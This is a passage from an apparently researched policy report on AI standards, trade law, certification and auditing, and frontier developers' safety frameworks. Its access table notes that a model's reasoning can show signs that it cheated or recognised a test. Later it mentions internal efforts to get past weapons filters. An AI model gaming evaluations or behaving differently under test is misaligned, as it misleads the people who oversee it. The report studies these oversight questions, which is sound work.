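The EU argued that European consumers expected sardines to be *Sardina pilchardus*. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Peru had to prove the Codex standard would be effective and appropriate. It found that Peru had done so, because clear labels would prevent confusion. The EU then changed its regulation. Although the Codex standard was voluntary, the EU could not contradict it without a good reason.

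A similar dispute could arise over AI. Suppose that ISO and IEC published a test for software that detects tumours, and a country required a different one. An exporter's government could ask why the international test was not good enough. But a vague standard would give that government little basis for a challenge, because a country can easily base a regulation on a standard that requires "appropriate accuracy" and then choose its own limit.

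To count as international under WTO rules, a standard must also come from a body open to all WTO members. The WTO's Appellate Body held this in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, ruling that a body countries could join only by invitation did not qualify. The ten-member network of AI institutes would probably fail this test unless it opened its membership, while ISO and IEC have a much stronger claim to qualify.

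It is also uncertain how much AI the agreement covers. It applies to products, so it clearly covers AI in a car or medical device. An online chatbot looks more like a service, and the WTO's services agreement has no equivalent of Article 2.4. The EU notified the TBT committee of its draft AI Act in 2021, which suggests that the agreement covers at least part of the Act, though it may not cover every online model.

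Even where the agreement applies, it does not oblige a government to regulate AI, so a country with no testing law cannot break Article 2.4 by ignoring a test. World trade law can therefore bring existing AI regulations closer together, but it cannot create a worldwide duty to test. Enforcement is also limited because only governments can bring disputes, and a losing government can block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

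### Markets and procurement

Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that standards can also spread without new laws. Governments can ask for them in purchase contracts, customers can prefer suppliers that follow them, and multinational companies can apply one set of rules everywhere to save money. According to Cihon, international standards had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries this way. He thought AI standards could also build trust between competing developers and governments, because a laboratory that publicly committed to a standard would reveal something about its practices without exposing its research.

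Cihon also argued that markets put little pressure on activities far removed from a sale, such as fundamental research. An employer buying hiring software can ask for evidence that the software treats applicants fairly, but has little reason to ask how safely the developer ran an experiment on a model it never sold. Yet a dangerous model could cause harm before anyone buys it, for instance if somebody stole it. Cihon concluded that standards for such work would need a concerted effort by AI researchers and others.

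Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that voluntary standards adapt faster than regulation, draw on more expertise and cross borders more easily. They concede that standards are not binding and that industry may capture the drafting, but say standards should be compared with regulation as it works in practice, including its delays and mistakes.

The comparison is reasonable, and the delay to the AI Act standards supports their case against the EU's approach. But their examples of successful digital standards include USB connectors and web protocols, where a company that ignores the standard ends up with a product that does not work with anyone else's. With safety standards, a company can save money by doing less safety work while other people bear much of the harm. Market pressure is therefore likely to spread common formats for test reports more easily than expensive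 tests that might delay a profitable model.

### Conditions that general-purpose AI lacks

Binding rules have been easiest to write for narrow products such as lane-keeping systems, whereas a general-purpose model can do tasks as different as writing a school essay and searching for software flaws. Governments could narrow the task by testing for one danger at a time, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Without that narrowing, numerical requirements are hard to keep. Even though it covers only driving, the regulation on automated driving replaced most of them with a safety case.

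Countries also need to see the danger as shared. Airlines, ships and banks can cause harm far from home, and so can AI, for instance if criminals use a model to attack hospitals abroad. But governments see AI as a source of military and economic power, and may tolerate risks in their own companies' models that they would not accept in a foreign aircraft. They also disagree about what counts as harm, as China's political criteria for chatbots show.

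Failures are easier to regulate when inspectors can count or measure them. A port inspector can count lifeboats, and a bank supervisor can calculate a capital ratio, though banks argue over how to weigh the risks. Some AI failures, such as leaked passwords, can also be counted. But regulators have to prevent the worst ones, such as a model helping to start an epidemic, from ever happening, so they must rely on indirect tests whose results can vary between laboratories.

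The ability to shut offenders out of a market is perhaps the most important condition, and AI meets it only partly. The EU can fine a developer or order a product off its market, and few large companies would give up European customers lightly. But exclusion works much better against companies that sell access to their models than against open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Aircraft and cars are easier to exclude because an aircraft has to land and a car has to be registered.

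Only a few companies build frontier models, so inspectors could visit all of them, which is one advantage AI has over shipping. However, most of these companies are American or Chinese, so a treaty that either country refused to join would leave out many of the most important developers.

### The UN call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework should have independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also called for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements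 for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Aviation is the best precedent of the three for a binding international standard, because national regulators decide whether to approve medicines, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards for nuclear power stations mostly do not bind states.

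The United States has been the most hostile of the major powers to global rules for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI. Yet four months later it voted for the UN rules on automated driving, which suggests that it is more willing to cooperate on rules for a specific product, especially if it can decide later whether to adopt them.

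China wants the UN to play a central role, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. It might still refuse foreign inspections of Chinese laboratories. The EU supports the UN's work on AI and has signed the Council of Europe's convention, but it has its own binding law and would presumably resist a global text that weakened that law.

A binding treaty within a year is very unlikely. SOLAS took more than five years to enter into force after governments adopted it in 1974, even though it replaced an existing treaty. The automated driving rules took about ten years to draft. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to lead most of the work.

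Governments could realistically agree within a year to report serious incidents in a common format and review one another's testing arrangements, as bank supervisors do. They could also choose one or two dangers to develop common tests for. None of this would bind developers at first, but national laws could later refer to the tests, and countries that trusted each other's institutes could begin to recognise their results. The United States could take part in the technical work without accepting a global regulator, as it did with automated driving.

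## Certifying AI developers and systems, and checking the certifiers

A country needs some reason to trust foreign certifiers before it accepts their certificates. A company that buys AI has the same problem. It may see a certificate on a supplier's website without knowing what the certifier examined, who paid for the work, or whether anyone checks the certifier.

### How a developer gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

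If the company that sells software for ranking job applicants wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, it hires a private certification body, because ISO does not inspect companies.

Certification starts by defining the scope, which is the set of products, activities and offices that the certificate will cover. The scope might include ranking software but leave out an experimental chatbot. Anyone who relies on the certificate should therefore read the scope first.

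The company then assesses its risks by listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and serious each problem is, and comparing the results with criteria it set for itself. In a separate impact assessment, it considers the consequences for people and society, such as the effect on a well-qualified 58-year-old whom the software ranks last.

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, including event logs, data quality checks and a way for staff to report concerns. The company chooses the controls that address its risks and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it has left out any others. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

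The outside audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the documents. An auditor might pick three complaints from rejected applicants and check whether staff handled them as the company's policy requires. The company must correct any major failing, such as having no impact assessment, before it can get a certificate. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit makes the final decision.

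The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the management system, and do a fuller audit before renewal. An AI developer may release several models between visits.

### What the certificate shows

CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders of the certification, and says that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have certified parts of their AI operations.

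The certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, keeps records and responds to problems. It provides very little evidence of how a model behaves, because auditors do not have to test any models and the standard, like EN 18286, sets no score that a model must reach.

### Who checks the certifier

General rules already forbid certification bodies to design a client's management system and then audit it. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, adds that the audit team must understand AI and its risks, and that the body must allow enough time for the client's size and complexity. A team auditing the hiring company, for example, needs somebody who knows how training data can lead to discrimination. Some certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006, including Anthropic's, which the company announced in January 2025,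 about six months before the standard came out.

An accreditor then checks the certification body by reviewing its procedures, reading some of its files and watching some of its auditors at work. According to CEPA, the UK Accreditation Service accredited BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026, the first accreditation under its scheme. BSI is also Britain's member of ISO, so it helps write standards that it also sells certificates for. Part of an accreditor's job is to make sure this commercial interest does not influence the audits. But accreditation is usually optional, so a buyer should check whether the certifier has it.

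Accreditors rarely redo a whole audit. If the auditors at the hiring company checked three good records and missed twenty bad ones, their file could still look complete.

### A self-certified emotion detector

Self-certification is cheaper, and the developer's own staff know the system best. It can also be a closer examination of the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried it on software that recognises emotions from faces, taken from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression.

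They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire covering six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. In earlier work, two of the researchers had found problems they could not fix because nobody still maintained the original software. This time the team rebuilt the model, tested it, improved it and went through the questionnaire again. They assessed only reliability and fairness, and did not have time to cover other areas with a similar level of risk.

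| Measure | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test images, before alterations | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy across four emotions | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence in its answers | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (uncertainty, at most 1.39) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Information on age, gender and race | None at first | Estimated for each image |

The two accuracy figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different sets of images, but the exercise clearly led to a better model. It also revealed a problem that was not apparent from the documents. The first model assigned almost equal confidence to each of the four emotions, as if it were guessing, although it was right about half the time.

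Autischer and colleagues count the rise in confidence as an improvement in reliability, but this is only partly convincing. The first model was far less confident than it should have been, while the improved one is right only 68% of the time and seems about ten points too confident. Users who relied on the confidence scores would have trusted the first version too little and would trust the second too much.

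The fairness result shows the main weakness of self-certification, which is that the people who built the model also decided how much its failures mattered. The improved model was right for only 45.61% of faces aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers could not find more images of older people and noted that older people were not the installation's main audience. They disclosed the gap and said that it would need fixing before certification for other uses, but still concluded that the system met the fairness criteria. This may be reasonable for an art installation, but a company with a product to sell would be under much more pressure to reach the same conclusion.

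The result would not satisfy the AI Act, for several reasons:

- The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.
- A questionnaire does not replace the Act's own conformity assessment or the provider's other duties, such as quality management.
- The Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, so no assessment could make those uses legal.

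Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a provider of an emotion recognition system can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has designated. Most of the standards are still drafts, so a provider that had to comply today would need the outside assessor.

### When the audited firm pays

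An outside auditor may not be independent. If the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, a strict auditor risks losing next year's contract to a lenient one. The company mostly wants the certificate, whereas its customers want to know about the problems. This incentive can weaken an audit even if the auditor never lies, because the auditor can ask fewer questions.

In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said that auditors paid by the firms they audit will always appear less impartial, and that accreditors exist to make them follow the rules. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, said that "being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible" at present. Many evaluators have other business with the companies whose systems they might assess. Shea Brown, head of the audit firm BABL AI, said that clients cannot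 tell which audit firms are competent.

Fathom has a stake in AI certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom sponsored a state certification bill while hoping to become a certifier under it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment on pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories in polluting industries had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. The experiment covered 473 plants, and about half of them, chosen at random, used the new system. It made four changes:

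- The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, which the paper calls back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they had picked a convenient number. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit.

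Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more honest under the new one. Incentives therefore probably matter more than the character of individual auditors. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

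### What carries over to AI

Because frontier AI has few developers, a regulator should find it fairly easy to organise central payment and random assignment of auditors. It could charge each developer a fee and use the money to pay an auditor chosen at random from an approved list. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified auditors. A firm that is good at checking records may be unable to judge whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. If only two or three teams can judge that, and some of them already work for the developer, the regulator will have very few auditors to choose from.

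Back-checks are even harder to apply to AI, because honest testers can disagree widely. The Korean and Singaporean institutes' scores for one model differed by 23 points. Particulates, by contrast, have a legal limit and an established method of measurement, so a large difference between two readings is suspicious. Before accusing an AI auditor of cheating, a regulator would need to know how much honest results vary. It could start by giving a second team the original logs and asking it to regrade a random sample, which avoids differences between test environments.

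A second auditor could revisit a random sample of companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and inspect different records. This would be a stronger check than having an accreditor watch the first auditor at work, because people tend to be more careful when they are being observed.

The experiment also relied on a regulator with the power to close plants. An AI developer has less reason to respond to an honest report if nobody can act on it. Better incentives for auditors would therefore help most where requirements are also enforceable.

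### Access to frontier models

Independent evaluators of frontier models also need access, which the developer usually controls. The kind of access determines what they can find out.

| What the evaluator can use | What this can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary product | Whether the safeguards stop harmful requests | What the model could do without them |
| A version with safeguards removed | The model's underlying capabilities | Whether the safeguards work |
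| The model's written reasoning | Signs that it cheated or recognised a test | Influences that the reasoning does not mention |
| The model's internal workings and training data | Whether it trained on the test questions | How customers will use it |
| Staff and internal records | Whether the developer followed its own rules | How the model behaves |

NIST's centre often gets model versions with reduced safeguards, but most outside researchers have only the ordinary product. Some large developers have promised to let outside evaluators examine their operations as well. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that such access produces useful results.

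The distinction in that title is important because an evaluator with complete access for three days might have time to run only a few tests. The developer might also choose the questions, or change the model between the test and the release. Even a thorough evaluation is of little use to the public if the developer can block its publication.

In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was unusually open about the limits on its evaluation of GPT-5. OpenAI had let METR read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users could not see in full. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to check the text because it had shared sensitive information, but readers could not tell whether the review had changed anything. A fairer arrangement would let the developer remove specific secrets and require the report to mark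 each removal.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The annual audits start in January 2028.

The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also counts operations from later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting up the training. A very capable model could still fall below the threshold if its developer trained it more efficiently.

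The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own published framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and recommend improvements. Like ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the audit mainly concerns what the company does. The law specifies topics that a framework must cover, such as catastrophic risks and the security of unreleased models, but a developer can satisfy the auditor by keeping fairly undemanding promises.

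The Illinois law addresses some of the problems with access and independence by giving auditors the materials they need and barring auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). But the developer still hires the auditor. Illinois also makes large developers contribute to the cost of running the scheme, so the state could collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors itself.

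The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer decides what to redact, within limits, and must explain its redactions where it can. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full report. This is a serious gap, because the state cannot easily check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing failure. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations, or 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

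### California's voluntary audits

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to have an audit. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) lists California among the governments that want mandatory AI audits, which suggests the state has gone further than it has.

The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly says that developers do not have to hire one of these auditors. The office of the senator who wrote the law calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

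These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract. The agency can consider conflicts of interest when it decides whether to suspend an organisation.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning one that checks controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. People will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months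 afterwards. Without that waiting period, an auditor can still hope for a job offer as soon as the audit ends.

An early version of SB 813 was also stronger. It would have helped certified developers in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case.

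BSA, a software industry association, welcomed amendments in August that removed a planned state commission and minimum safety standards. It still opposed both bills because it feared California would create a separate system while international standards were being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the bills and called for mandatory national requirements. BSA's concern is reasonable, but SB 813 requires the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept suitable audits done for other purposes.

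California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or the child's parent, can sue.

Even a compulsory audit can achieve little without enforcement. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The law applies only to certain tools and lets employers judge whether theirs count, so some of the others may have been complying, but outsiders could not tell which.

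### Britain's plan for an assurance market

The British government tried to improve auditing without making it compulsory. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which includes testing, auditing and certification. They added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thought that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. That figure is more an ambition than a forecast, because it would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years.

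The roadmap aimed to turn AI assurance into a profession. The government planned to bring together a group of experts and organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, and then a framework of the skills assessors need. It preferred to certify or register individual professionals first, because the technical standards were too immature to certify their methods. The group would also work out what information assessors should get from their clients, who often refuse to share details of their models or data. An £11 million fund would support new assurance techniques.

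Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026. The official website now labels the roadmap as that government's work. The label does not cancel the roadmap, but the roadmap has no basis in law, so the new ministers can drop it or let it lapse.

The Ada Lovelace Institute reached a similar view of the profession's needs in July 2025, after interviewing people who work in AI assurance. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, the interviewees had no common standards and did not agree on who should write them. Participants from several organisations suggested their own was best placed to lead the work. The institute thought reputation and customer trust could encourage companies to pay for assurance, but its interviewees doubted this would be enough without regulation and legal liability. One, who worked on certifying AI audits, thought the simplest way to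 build the profession was to make audits widely compulsory. Compulsory audits would create demand, but with so few qualified assessors, a government that introduced them too quickly would probably get a lot of poor audits.

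## How firms set their own rules and accept voluntary testing

From 2028, auditors will check whether the frontier developers covered by Illinois law follow their own safety frameworks. The audits therefore depend largely on what each developer has promised, and no outside body has to approve those promises. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve.

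### How a safety framework works

A developer starts by choosing which risks to cover. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI pays closest attention to capabilities that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, testers must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework does not cover harms such as software unfairly rejecting job applicants.

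The developer then sets capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Evaluations are supposed to establish whether a model has reached a threshold. Testers cannot ask a volunteer to make a pathogen, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or supervised experiments with harmless materials. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about real weapons.

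Anthropic used to specify its evaluations in advance. In October 2024 it replaced this practice with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This explanation is reasonable, but outsiders can no longer look up which score would trigger the safeguards.

### One risk in three frameworks

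Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover biological and chemical weapons in their frameworks. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). For Google DeepMind's threshold, the table uses the wording of version 3.0, from September 2025. The account of Google DeepMind's approval process comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

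| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
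| Safeguards at that threshold | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, attack testing and security controls | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before release | A safety case before wide release |
| Higher threshold | The model replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | The model helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help | No separate critical level in version 3.0 |
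| Response at the higher threshold | Similar safeguards for more uses, and advice to policymakers | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None specified separately |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

All three companies' thresholds leave room for judgment. Two careful teams could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model's help was "significant" or "meaningful". OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 is useful because if a developer compared each new model only with the previous one, each increase could look small even after the total had become dangerous.

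OpenAI has to reduce risks "sufficiently" before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objected that the safeguards sections generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic promises to keep or improve its current protections, which gives outsiders something to check. It expects, but does not guarantee, that these protections will stop determined attackers from getting around the filters.

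Google DeepMind's framework depends heavily on who sits on the internal body and what evidence they accept. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, describes the stronger security standard in the April 2026 update as an improvement, but the new governance section as thin and external accountability as limited. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which lets the company decide when to involve them.

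The policies differ most at the higher threshold. OpenAI's commitment to halt development is, as written, stricter than anything in the matching part of Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the threshold and writes the safeguards that would end the halt. In a similar case involving hacking, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed in August that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The disclosure was unusually open, but being unable to rule out a capability is different from finding it, and that difference can determine whether development has to stop.

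### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress runs at double its usual rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means getting two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold total gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9², or 81-fold.

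Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026. The July version made clear that the company would not meet it if AI tools sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace steady. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with a cut-off date one week after the July revision, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Measurements of AI progress are probably too rough to distinguish the two.

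METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought they probably had not. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the models or specify how much acceleration the company expects.

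Using forecasts is sensible, since safeguards could arrive too late if Anthropic waited for proof, but it makes the decision harder to check. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert, but it does not require a pause. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is much higher, but reaching it calls for a halt. One way to reach it is for progress to continue at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

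On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. Amodei described these steps as voluntary. A company can do more than its framework requires, but it can also reverse a voluntary step without breaking any rule.

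### How firms change their promises

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next risk level. The version in force in May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

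Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does little about the risks from another's models. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, the strictest promises will disappear across the industry. Anthropic kept part of its old commitment. It will still delay development if needed when it clearly leads in highly capable models, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and its own protections fall short of theirs.

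OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it must stay more protective than the other developer.

Smaller amendments can matter too. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model. Eight days later, it released the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic said that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the change would not much affect the risks the standard addressed. This may be right, but a company that can edit a requirement just before it applies is under less pressure to meet it.

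Some changes came from experience. Anthropic admitted that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed testing.

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with the power to appoint directors. The company must publish each new version, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect, so the public can see what has changed but isn't guaranteed time to object beforehand. Staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outsider reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

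Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a roadmap of safety goals and graded its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal method of getting past its weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that failure would have been visible, which makes it more informative than a promise to maintain "robust" safeguards.

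### From the White House to Seoul

Companies have also made joint promises, usually at a government's request. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have new models tested by their own staff and by outsiders before release, protect the models from theft, and report publicly on their capabilities and limits. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies intended to follow them until laws on the same subjects took effect. The White House set no common tests, and no penalties for breaking the commitments.

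The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The signatories included China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), which is party to few Western agreements on AI.

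The Seoul commitments spread the idea of a safety framework well beyond the three companies that already had one. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could both meet the commitments while accepting very different risks. Governments could not force a company to publish its framework, and several signatories missed the deadline.

### What firms share and report now

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on subjects such as testing for biological risks and working with outside assessors. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. This can be useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. But the companies that pay for the forum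 also govern it, and they do not have to follow its guidance.

Reporting under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct is open to a wider range of firms. The OECD launched the system in February 2025 and published reports from about twenty organisations that April. Firms answer the same questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models, govern themselves and label AI-generated content. This makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not check whether their answers are true. A firm can also write "we conduct extensive red-teaming" without stating how many testers it employed or for how long.

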